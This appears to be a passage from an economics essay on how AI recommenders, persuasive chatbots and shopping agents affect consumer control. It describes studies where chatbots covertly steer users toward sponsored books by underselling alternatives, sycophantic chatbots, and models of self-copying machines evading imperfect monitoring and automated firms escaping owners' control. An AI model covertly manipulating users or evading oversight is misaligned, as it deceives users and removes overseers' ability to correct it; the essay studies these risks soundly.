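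The result bears more on Galbraith's question about welfare than on control. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much people valued Facebook, not what they bought or whether the advertisements had changed what they wanted. They would have found the same result whether advertising had no effect on people's wants or changed them without annoying anyone. The persuading bakery's customers might likewise say they found its messages about digestion quite useful.

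Users who saw no advertisements in their newsfeed also lived among people who did. They could see advertisements elsewhere, copy friends who had bought something on Facebook, and choose from a range of products that advertising had helped to create. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison measures what happens when one person stops seeing the advertisements, and that prices, products and Facebook might change if everybody stopped seeing them.

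The television study also cannot test Galbraith's largest claim, that advertising as a whole keeps people wanting more goods and working to pay for them. If decades of advertising had done this to everyone, shoppers in every television market would have changed together, as would Facebook users with and without advertisements, so comparing these groups would not reveal the effect. Shapiro and colleagues counted an advertisement's effect for only a year or so after it ran, which leaves out tastes that form over a childhood. Testing the claim would mean comparing whole societies, or the same society over generations, and these differ in so many other ways that advertising's effect would be hard to isolate. The evidence therefore supports Hayek's defence of the individual shopper much better on which brand she buys than on how much she wants to buy.

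## How AI recommendation and persuasion change what people choose

A television advertisement gives everyone the same message, and the advertiser learns only later, from sales, whether it worked. A recommender system is software that picks videos, songs or products for each person individually and adjusts to how that person responds. A chatbot can also argue for a product and answer objections. The weak effect of television advertising on established brands is therefore a poor guide to what recommender systems and chatbots can do.

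### Learning from people the system has already influenced

A video service's recommender scores each video for each user based on what she has watched before, what the video is like, and circumstances such as the time of day. It shows her the videos with the highest scores and records which ones she watches, skips or shares. The service then retrains the recommender on these records. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, call this a feedback loop, because the system learns from people's choices and its suggestions then influence what they choose next.

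From the second round on, the system collects data about someone it has partly shaped. Suppose the bakery takes orders through an app that puts white bread at the top of a shopper's screen. After a year she has bought forty white loaves and two rye. Some of those purchases reflect her taste and others the order of the list, but the records don't separate the two. If the app never shows her sourdough, it collects no evidence that she would like it, so it has no basis for recommending it.

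The training goal also matters. Suppose a user watches 30 minutes a day if the service shows her baking videos and 20 minutes if it shows her celebrity gossip. After ten days of gossip, she acquires a taste for it and watches 50 minutes a day. A system trained to maximise today's viewing will show her baking. Over a 30-day month, however, baking yields 30 × 30 = 900 minutes, while gossip yields 10 × 20 + 20 × 50 = 1,200. Gossip yields more over any period longer than 15 days. Nobody has to instruct the system to change her taste, because training rewards whatever raises the total, whether it suits her existing tastes or changes them.

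That incentive doesn't prove that any service changes people's tastes this way. A system would have to detect the effect in noisy data, weeks after showing the videos that caused it. The user may also be glad to have her new taste, as Hayek was to have his taste for Austen.

### A campaign that told people to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 campaign by one of China's largest short-video services to get users to go to bed. The campaign changed those users' recommendations for weeks afterwards. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the service slightly raised the clips' scores for a random tenth of its users, and stopped doing so for each user once they had received one.

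Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75 percent *more* time on the app in those early hours and 2.18 percent more time on it overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in their feeds was also about 4 percent higher than in other users' feeds, and the share of videos about books was 2.4 percent lower. These changes are small, since gaming made up only about 4 percent of a typical feed.

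Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed tastes that the recommender had missed. The recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. The campaign showed them these videos, they watched, and retraining extended what the system had learned to related videos. The kinds of video that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans already tended to see. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign's change to the rankings did not cover, stayed the same, which counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

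However, the records can't show whether these tastes were old or new, because a user who had always liked celebrity videos and one who came to like them that week would both have watched more of them. Extra viewing also isn't good evidence of what people wanted on reflection. Someone who watches gaming clips at three in the morning may wish the app had let her sleep. The service had publicly set out to help her do so, but its recommender chose videos based on what she watched.

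### The same shoppers with different software

Barlacchi and colleagues used a simulation to study how such loops affect overall demand. They started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then simulated two more years. Each simulated choice came either from a recommended list of 20 items or from a rule that imitated a person choosing alone. They varied the share of choices that came from the list, tried eight recommenders, and retrained each one every simulated month.

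In the Amazon simulation, relying more on recommendations generally concentrated demand on fewer products. The measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally and approaches 1 when one product takes nearly all sales. With one recommender, it rose from 0.71 when people ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. When people took 80 percent of their choices from this recommender instead of 20 percent, coffee sold 36 percent more and electrical outlets sold 86 percent less. Another recommender, which suggests items similar to a person's past purchases, had much milder effects. Demand for music changed little with any of the recommenders.

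Each simulated person's purchases also became less varied over time. But this happened at every level of reliance on recommendations, including none, so the recommenders can't be the whole cause. When a person chose without recommendations, the simulation drew 40 percent of her options from things she had bought before, which would narrow anyone's purchases.

The simulation shows that the same simulated shoppers, starting from the same purchase histories, can produce quite different demand depending on which software a shop installs, though it can't establish how real shoppers behave. A factory that based its production on those sales would be responding to the software as well as the shoppers. For a product with high fixed costs, such as the bakery's gluten-free loaf, a drop in visibility could determine whether anyone makes it.

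### Selling books by conversation

The best evidence on persuasion by chatbots comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Early in 2026 they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose an e-book to receive. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

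Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. In one version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In another, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. A third version kept this instruction but added a warning and "Sponsored" labels. In a fourth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

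| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

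The third column shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

One book in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one 20 percent of the time. Among 100 people whom the chatbot tried to persuade, about 61 chose a sponsored book. If the same 100 had used the search page, about 22 would have, which is barely above the random rate. The chatbot therefore moved at least 39 of them from an unsponsored book to a sponsored one. The true number could be higher, because anyone who moved in the opposite direction would offset part of the effect. Allowing for chance, this minimum is between about 33 and 45. A comparison of the two undisclosed chatbot versions shows that the instruction to persuade accounts for about 34 of the 39, so using a chatbot without that instruction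 made little difference.

The five models did not differ detectably in how well they persuaded. All of them are now several generations old.

Salvi and colleagues also classified what the chatbots wrote. Nearly every description of a sponsored book used superlatives or emotional language, and many tied the book to something the reader had mentioned. The chatbots rarely made plainly false claims. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach warnings or reservations to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one, and they often described unsponsored books flatly, with no reason to read them. Readers chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot disparaged or undersold the alternatives more, and this predicted their choices better than praise for the sponsored book did. However, the chatbots chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

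Labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The labelled group took part two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes this comparison slightly less reliable than the others. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. A reader can learn from "Sponsored" that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the lukewarm sentence about the other book was part of the promotion.

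Without labels, only 22.3 percent of people in the persuasion group reported any bias. Those who noticed it usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting. In the covert version, 14.6 percent reported bias, and people still chose sponsored books at nearly twice the rate of those using the search page.

### Whether the redirected readers lost anything

After choosing, each person could keep the book or take a dollar instead. If the chatbots had talked people into books they didn't want, more people should have taken the dollar. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept their book, depending on the version, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion versions, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their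 minds.

Salvi and colleagues may be too generous in concluding that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, because in every group most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. Someone who barely wants any of the books will give up one they were persuaded to choose as readily as one they chose freely. The groups of about 400 were also large enough to detect a 10-point difference in sponsored choices, but the study could have missed a drop of a few points in how many people kept their book.

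Still, the result suggests that the typical reader lost very little, partly because every book in the catalogue came from a list of readers' favourites and sponsorship went to good and mediocre titles alike. Real sponsorship could do readers more harm, because publishers have more reason to pay for persuasion when a book is weak than when it would sell well anyway.

Even if no reader ended up worse off, readers had lost some control over which book they got. On Pettit's account, a reader's preference controls the outcome only if she would have received a different book had she preferred a different one. For at least 39 readers in 100, the outcome depended on which book a random draw had marked as sponsored. In a real shop, it would depend on who paid. Although sponsorship strongly influenced the choice of title, readers still decided the kind of book, because the chatbot found its candidates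 by searching for what they had asked for. A person who wanted a crime novel would mostly see crime novels.

This may be a minor loss for readers, but producers also learn from these choices. Suppose 200 of the bakery's customers have switched to rye, and an assistant could redirect them as effectively as the chatbots redirected readers. It would win back 78 white loaves a week, worth $265 after the cost of flour. Doubling an average television campaign would bring in $27. The bakery might then keep paying the assistant and never bake rye, while its sales figures made the town appear to love white bread. A settled taste in bread is probably harder to change than a choice among unfamiliar novels, so 78 loaves is probably too many. But even a quarter of that effect would earn more than twice as much as doubling the television campaign.

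### Hayek's brakes in a private conversation

Hayek argued that no one producer can determine what people want, because rival producers also try to persuade them, they can choose among offers, and they are influenced by what other buyers do. All three checks are weaker when a single assistant stands between a buyer and every seller.

Rival bakeries can still compete, but for the assistant's recommendation. If the assistant recommends whichever bakery pays most, the buyer hears a good case for that bakery and poor ones for its rivals, all in the same helpful tone. The chatbots in the experiment did this by describing unsponsored books flatly. In a supermarket, each brand writes its own labels, so a rival can't weaken them.

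The buyer still chooses, but the assistant selects the options. In the experiment, the chatbots received five books from each search of the catalogue. People could ask for more, and outside the experiment they can use a different assistant or go to a shop. Competition between assistants could restore much of this check on firms, provided that people can tell which assistants steer them. In the experiment most people couldn't, and they rated the chatbots more highly than the search page.

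Buyers learn less from each other when an AI assistant advises each of them privately. Two neighbours who saw the same advertisement can discuss it. If an assistant tells one of them that rye bread is hard on the stomach and the other that it goes stale, neither has much reason to suspect a campaign. They can still compare the bread itself, and such comparisons should remain a good check on persuasion for anything people buy often and judge quickly. They will help less with a pension or a course of treatment, where the buyer may not discover a mistake for years.

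The experiment left out some of these protections by design. Participants were not supposed to look the books up elsewhere, chose only once, and had no friends present. Its figures are best read as estimates of what persuasion can do when few such protections are in place.

Evidence from real conversations is thin. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 shopping conversations from the database of Aiso, a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers. The assistants offered options in 52 of them, but the user wrote again about the same purchase in only 18, and nobody said whether they had bought anything. Tannenbaum also cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5 percent of American AI users said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it, and the same proportion said a chatbot had put them off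 a purchase. So people act on this advice, but nobody yet knows how often they would have chosen differently without it.

### What buyers stand to gain

Defenders of consumer sovereignty can point out that AI also helps firms find out what people want. The Mises Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Consumer Sovereignty* argues that AI works in consumers' favor because it makes their changing preferences easier for companies to follow. The post gives little evidence, but the argument can be made stronger. If 300 people ask an assistant where to find sourdough, their requests show demand before anyone has baked a loaf, which sales figures can't do. An assistant could also tell 40 scattered people who need gluten-free bread about the one bakery that makes it.

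The sleep campaign offers some support for this. Afterward, users watched a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category, which suggests that the recommender got better at matching videos to people. The book experiment offers less support, because although people enjoyed using the chatbots, they were no more confident than the search users that their book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it.

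Another worry is that chatbots will tell people whatever they like to hear, because that sells. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to boost their confidence in their leaning.

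The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people, and about 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely choices spread. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the opposite. People probably discounted the flattery and used the information. Most of this benefit disappeared with the more flattering chatbot, but it didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot at all.

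People did not want more flattery either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance, but they give a company no reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All favoured the user's side, and this tendency has not grown since 2024.

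The ordinary chatbot seemed to push people apart in only one decision, how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, which was also the decision most like shopping. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so one such result among 30 decisions is unremarkable, though it would still be worth repeating the test with more products. The conversations lasted four minutes at most, so the study can't rule out that people come to want more flattery from a chatbot they talk to every day. Some of the users who fought to keep GPT-4o wanted to preserve a relationship they had built over many months.

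This is good news about flattery, but it doesn't apply to sponsorship. People can tell when a chatbot is flattering them and can switch if they dislike it. A sponsored chatbot favours the advertiser over the user, and most readers in the book experiment never noticed, so they had no reason to switch.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). The ads appear on the free and low-cost tiers (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*). In September, OpenAI also opened them to Amazon's advertisers (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that more than 100,000 businesses had advertised, up from the 20,000 that The Information reported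 for late August.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's advertising revenue at $1 billion a year as of the end of August. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so that is at most about a dollar a year for each of them. Facebook was earning about three dollars a *month* from each user in 2022. OpenAI therefore has much to gain from making its advertisements work better.

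For now, ChatGPT's ads are closer to the book experiment's neutral listing than to its persuasion. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and that advertisers then compete in an auction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a separate system writes the answers so that a fault in the advertising system can't delay a reply. This separation also resembles one of the safeguards that Salvi and colleagues recommend, keeping recommendation apart from selling.

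Early results from ads in ChatGPT were unimpressive. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) found that the ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate but performed poorly after the click. Later in August, advertising agencies complained publicly that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). This fits the experiment, where listing sponsored books first in a chat had very little effect.

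Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September, come closer to persuasion. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026) describes them as agents that a business sponsors and that a user can talk to after clicking its advertisement. The user has chosen to talk to the seller's agent and should know that it represents the seller. The nearest match in the experiment is the labelled version, in which 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book. A Sponsored Agent has a narrower reach, though, because it doesn't also present itself as a neutral guide to other sellers' products.

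### European rules on manipulation

OpenAI opened direct purchase of ChatGPT advertisements in Europe on 31 August, so European law now matters to this business. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers techniques that work below a person's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, but only if they seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that obeys other laws is not in itself harmful manipulation.

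The covert chatbot in the book experiment would probably meet every condition of the ban except the last, significant harm. It hid its purpose and changed what people chose, but reading one popular novel instead of another does not significantly harm anyone. The ban is more likely to apply to a chatbot that steers people into ruinous loans.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an older law, comes closer to protecting consumers' control for its own sake. It prohibits practices that distort their decisions, without requiring proof that they ended up worse off. A trader also breaks it by hiding the commercial purpose of a message, if this is likely to lead the average consumer to a purchase she would not otherwise have made. A covert sales chatbot would probably break this rule. Labelling the chatbot would give the trader a much better defence, although in the experiment the labelled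 chatbot redirected nearly as many people as the covert one.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A person who switches to that version leaves most of the personal feedback loop, though what is popular with other users may still affect what she sees.

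These rules are all harder to enforce against a chatbot than against a poster, because the chatbot's advertisement exists only in a private conversation, differs for each customer, and may consist of what the chatbot left out. Complaints will reveal few cases if fewer than one person in four notices anything wrong. Salvi and colleagues therefore propose independent audits of the instructions that companies give their chatbots, since the instruction to sell is written down even when the customer never sees it.

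## When the buyer is not a person

In the book experiment, chatbots tried to influence the reader's choice, but the reader still made it. A shopping agent, an AI system that chooses or buys products for a person, can make the choice itself. If agents buy the town's bread, the bakery's software responds to the agents' orders, and the townspeople influence the bakery only to the extent that those orders match what they want.

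A person who delegates her shopping can still influence what is bought. If her agent buys rye because she asked for it, her preference still governs the outcome in Pettit's sense. But few people give complete instructions. If she asks only for good bread, the agent has to decide everything else, and its choice may depend on things that neither she nor the bakery knows.

### What shopping agents buy

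Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what agents do with vague instructions. The shop showed eight products at a time, in two rows of four, using Amazon listings for goods such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. They told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to pick something suitable for a typical person. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

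In some ways the agents shopped much as people do. They preferred cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews, and their price elasticities, between −1.6 and −2.2, were close to earlier estimates for human shoppers choosing among brands. But a product's position on the page also mattered a great deal. All three models favoured the top row. Within a row, GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude the two middle columns. A product that Claude chose 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. With Claude or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales.

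Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove this bias. Their choices changed much more when they were told what the customer cared about. A 10 percent price cut normally raised the odds of Claude choosing a product by about 20 percent, but it raised them by about 81 percent when the instructions added that the customer was sensitive to price. The newest models also almost never failed when the customer named a budget, a colour or a brand. So a customer keeps a good deal of control over what her agent buys if she says what she wants. Otherwise, much of the choice depends on the model's default tendencies.

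Those habits differ between models and can change when a model is updated. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25 percent of the time. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The products stayed the same, but the new version favoured a different office lamp, another Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and a slight preference for the bottom row became a preference for the top one.

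If most people shopped through that model, the maker of the first lamp would have to cut production even though customers wanted the same thing as before, so the cut would not be responsiveness. Google presumably had no view about office lamps, so its update would affect the lamp maker much as rain affects a wheat farm.

Sellers can learn to exploit an agent's habits. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one product's features and the sales of its competitors, and asked it to rewrite the product's title without inventing anything. The new titles raised market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude was buying, 4.8 points with Gemini and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. The rewrites had no clear effect in three quarters of the cases, but a mousepad gained 21.8 points after "non-slip" and "waterproof" were moved nearer the front of its title.

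These are large gains for a few minutes of editing. If a product with an eighth of the market gains 5 percentage points, its sales rise by 40 percent. Doubling the median brand's television advertising raises its sales by only about one percent. The gains from editing would probably shrink if all eight sellers rewrote their titles. The three models are also more than a year old, and newer models in the study made fewer simple mistakes, such as failing to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products. GPT-4.1 still failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time when the price difference was small.

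### Platforms that sell the top row

A shopping platform decides which products appear at the top and can charge sellers for those positions. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a platform and six sellers, each trying to earn as much as possible. The sellers offered products of different quality to a simulated shopping agent with biases like those in Allouah and colleagues' study. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform adjusted how much its ranking depended on sellers' payments, and the sellers adjusted their bids and product descriptions. The platform and sellers learned by trial and error, without communicating or knowing that the agent was biased.

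Affonso measured consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When both the platform and the sellers learned, it fell by 37.1 percent compared with a market in which the platform ranked products by quality and sellers described them plainly. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27.0 percent, and when only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6 percent. Better sellers earned more on each sale and could afford to put more into their descriptions. As long as the platform ranked by quality, the most polished listings therefore tended to be for good products. Once the platform sold the best positions, weak sellers could buy them, and the worst seller's share of purchases rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

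The size of these losses depends heavily on how Affonso set up the simulated market. The agent gives position far more weight than quality and price. Sellers can't cut their prices, and the platform earns money only from their bids. Shoppers can't leave, so the platform loses nothing by serving them badly. In a real market, some would switch to another shop or agent if they noticed, but a person who has handed over her shopping may never see the products her agent passed over. Even when simulated people overruled half of the agent's choices, consumer surplus was 15.1 percent lower.

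The simulation is more convincing about where the problem comes from. When Affonso gave the agent no biases, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together almost disappeared. Position bias alone accounted for most of the loss. A company that fixed position bias in its agent would therefore give its users back much of their influence over what platforms show and sellers make.

### When agents' mistakes cancel out

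An agent's mistakes can harm its user without misleading firms. If one agent orders white bread for someone who wanted rye, and another orders rye for someone who wanted white, both people get the wrong loaf, but the bakery still knows how many of each the town wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give conditions under which prices still reflect what people want despite such mistakes. Each buyer must be too small to affect the price much, and the mistakes must be independent and average to zero.

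Suppose agents order bread for 1,000 households, and each agent is equally likely to order one loaf too many or one too few. If their mistakes are independent, most of them cancel out, and the weekly total will typically be wrong by about 30 loaves. If all the agents run on the same model and make the same mistake in the same week, the total will be wrong by 1,000 loaves, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. These mistakes still average zero over many weeks, but the bakery has to decide each week how much to bake. If every agent always orders one loaf too many, the total will be 1,000 loaves too high every week, and averaging over many weeks won't remove the error.

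The shopping experiments suggest that real agents often fail these conditions. A preference for the top row pushes every purchase towards whichever products a shop puts there. People who use the same model also share its biases, so their mistakes aren't independent. An update to a popular model can shift millions of small orders at once, affecting prices much as if one very large buyer had changed its mind.

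Some of this is easy to prevent. If a shop shuffled its products for each visit, a preference for the top row would favour no particular product, and these mistakes would largely cancel out. Competition between agents would also help where their biases differ, as when GPT-4.1 and Claude preferred different columns. Neither remedy would help a brand that every model overlooks.

Agents could also give people more influence. Hadfield and Koh expect them to do market research and compare prices at much lower cost than a person could, which would let people choose among far more sellers. They also cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' mistakes lower market prices enough to leave buyers better off overall. This would not give buyers more control, though, because the lower prices come from choices they didn't intend.

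### Firms that buy from each other

A shopping agent shops for a person, but much of an economy consists of firms buying from other firms. The chain of orders that Mises described gives people influence over those purchases only if it ends with a person buying something. If it doesn't, a mill may be just as busy, but its work no longer follows what anybody wants. McAllester's model assumes that human buyers set the final prices, so this problem doesn't arise.

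In the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagined how an economy might come to run without people. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, each time because this is more profitable. An investment fund run by an algorithm then buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Every firm is efficient and the economy keeps growing, but none of its products are made for people.

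Alexander's simplest case has only two firms. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they could keep expanding even if no person wanted steel or robots.

He also gave a good reason to doubt that this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of purchases should lead back to a human buyer. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. He thought the same was true of ownership, since an investment fund that owns another fund must eventually belong to somebody. So a loop could form only by accident, or because each layer of firms between a mine and its final customers departed slightly from what the next layer wanted. Mises would reply that a firm loses money if it departs far from its customers' wishes.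 But a small departure may lose a firm too little money to be worth correcting, and a hundred small departures could add up to a large one.

In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (Consulting by RPM, 2016), Robert Murphy, an economist in Mises's tradition, also objects that the two firms need iron ore. If people own the mines, robots can't multiply without the owners' approval. The firms would have to offer the owners something they want, so human wants would again influence production.

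Murphy's reply works as long as the ore keeps its value and its owners can enforce their rights. It also shifts influence from consumers to owners. The mine owners could stop the robots because they own the ore, but people who only buy things made of steel could not.

### Machines that copy themselves

Alexander thought people would most likely drop out of the economy by accident. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) built a model in which a tiny accident can be enough to cause this, even though people own all the firms and electricity. The economy uses machines and electricity to make consumer goods and new machines. Each machine lasts for one round of production, so it has to make one replacement to keep the number of machines steady. Its software determines how much of its output goes into new machines, and copies itself onto each of them. People can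 cut off a machine's electricity, but they can't rewrite its software.

Suppose each machine has enough electricity to make three units of output. With the software that is best for people, each machine makes one replacement machine and two units of consumer goods. After a copying error, one machine makes 1.01 new machines and 1.99 units of consumer goods. If machines and consumer goods sell for the same price and buyers can't tell the machines apart, the firm that uses the faulty machine avoids the losses that were supposed to correct firms that strayed from what buyers want. The faulty software spreads by one percent a round, and later errors can produce versions that copy themselves even faster.

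The machines share a fixed supply of electricity, so each gets less as they multiply. The only stable outcome is that each machine produces just enough to replace itself, leaving nothing for people to consume. People still own the electricity, but its price has fallen to zero because a firm that makes only a replacement machine has nothing left to pay for it. In this model, owning an essential input gives people nothing to bargain with, contrary to what Murphy's defence assumes.

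The efficient economy is unstable in the model because the model assumes imperfect transparency, meaning that buyers cannot see exactly what each machine's software does. If they could, the price of machines that make too many copies could fall to zero. Firms would then have no reason to give those machines much electricity, and the machines would die out, leaving the efficient economy stable without any other change to the model.

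Ely and Szentes argue that even very accurate monitoring isn't enough if it falls short of perfect. Suppose inspectors count how many new machines each machine makes, and their count can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. A normal machine never shows a count above 1.1, so anything higher reveals a fault. If large errors are rare, a machine that makes 1.01 copies might exceed 1.1 only 0.5 percent of the time. Even if people then destroy everything it made, the faulty machines multiply each round by

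1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005

and after 1,000 rounds there are about 140 times as many.

This result depends on the assumption that the inspectors' errors become vanishingly rare as they approach the maximum. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the faulty machine would exceed 1.1 five percent of the time. The multiplier would then be 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, and destroying the suspect machines would eliminate the fault. The assumption is reasonable, because real measurement errors probably do tail off, but some imperfect inspections would be good enough if their errors didn't.

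The model also gives people few ways to respond. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), discussing an earlier draft, suggested adding rising costs, which would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing, and a wider range of arrangements between people and machines. People might also install software on every new machine from a master copy they had checked, so that errors wouldn't pass from one generation to the next. The model still shows that profit and loss can fail to protect people when buyers can't see what they are buying, even if every firm tries to make a profit and people own everything, but it leaves open whether automated economies will stop serving people.

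### A web of companies that sells cheaply to people

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about the same danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software that can manage staff and make deals, and those that hold back lose business. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading mostly with each other, because they work faster than firms with people in them. Eventually the automated firms form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

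Customers benefit for a long time. The companies sell them plentiful goods at very low prices, so regulators who look for harm to consumers can't find any. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies no longer need to appease anyone, and they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

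Critch tells the story three times. In one version software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers, and in the third the banks automate to keep up. All three versions end the same way because faster competitors keep replacing slower ones. He thinks making each AI system behave well may not be enough, and that people also need ways to reduce the competitive pressure.

The middle of the story matters most for consumer sovereignty. Customers are satisfied at that point, and they cannot tell from their purchases that anything is wrong. In Barry's terms they are lucky, and they find out that they had no power only when they stop getting what they want.

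The story is less clear about why firms that belong to people would stop working for them. Competition can force a firm to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine what happens to the profits. An automated firm could match its rivals and still pay its owners, who could spend the money on clean water. Critch's ending requires owners to lose control as well, perhaps because each board gives its software more freedom for fear of falling behind. That is plausible, since reviewing every deal would slow a board down. The outcome would then depend mainly on whether owners keep control of their firms, since customers in the story never had much control over them.

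### Wages, ownership and people's share of spending

Kulveit and colleagues describe a more gradual way for people to lose influence, which requires neither copying errors nor a closed loop. They note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP and pay for human labour about 60 percent. People direct so much production because they have money to spend, and most of them earn it by working. If AI replaces their labour, their wages will fall. Unless redistribution grows enormously, their spending will fall too, and firms will produce for whoever has the money instead.

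One reply is that people's purchasing power doesn't have to fall with their wages, because they can have an income without working. When a bakery stops paying bakers, the money it saves goes to its owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. If people own the automated firms, they receive the profits, and a government can tax those profits to pay everyone an income.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy in this way, but argue that people could still lose influence relative to the rest of the economy. Suppose the economy grows from $100 to $1,400 while household spending doubles from $70 to $140. People can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 to 10 percent. The other $1,260 might go on computing centres, power stations and robots that automated firms buy from each other. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They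 also describe an absolute version, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

A low share of spending doesn't prove that people have lost control. A society that saves a lot also spends a small share of its income on consumer goods, and it may be building factories to make more of them later. People still have control if they can redirect the $1,260. If they own the firms and can take the profits out whenever they like, they have chosen to invest. If software keeps reinvesting the money and its owners can't stop it, people no longer control much of the economy.

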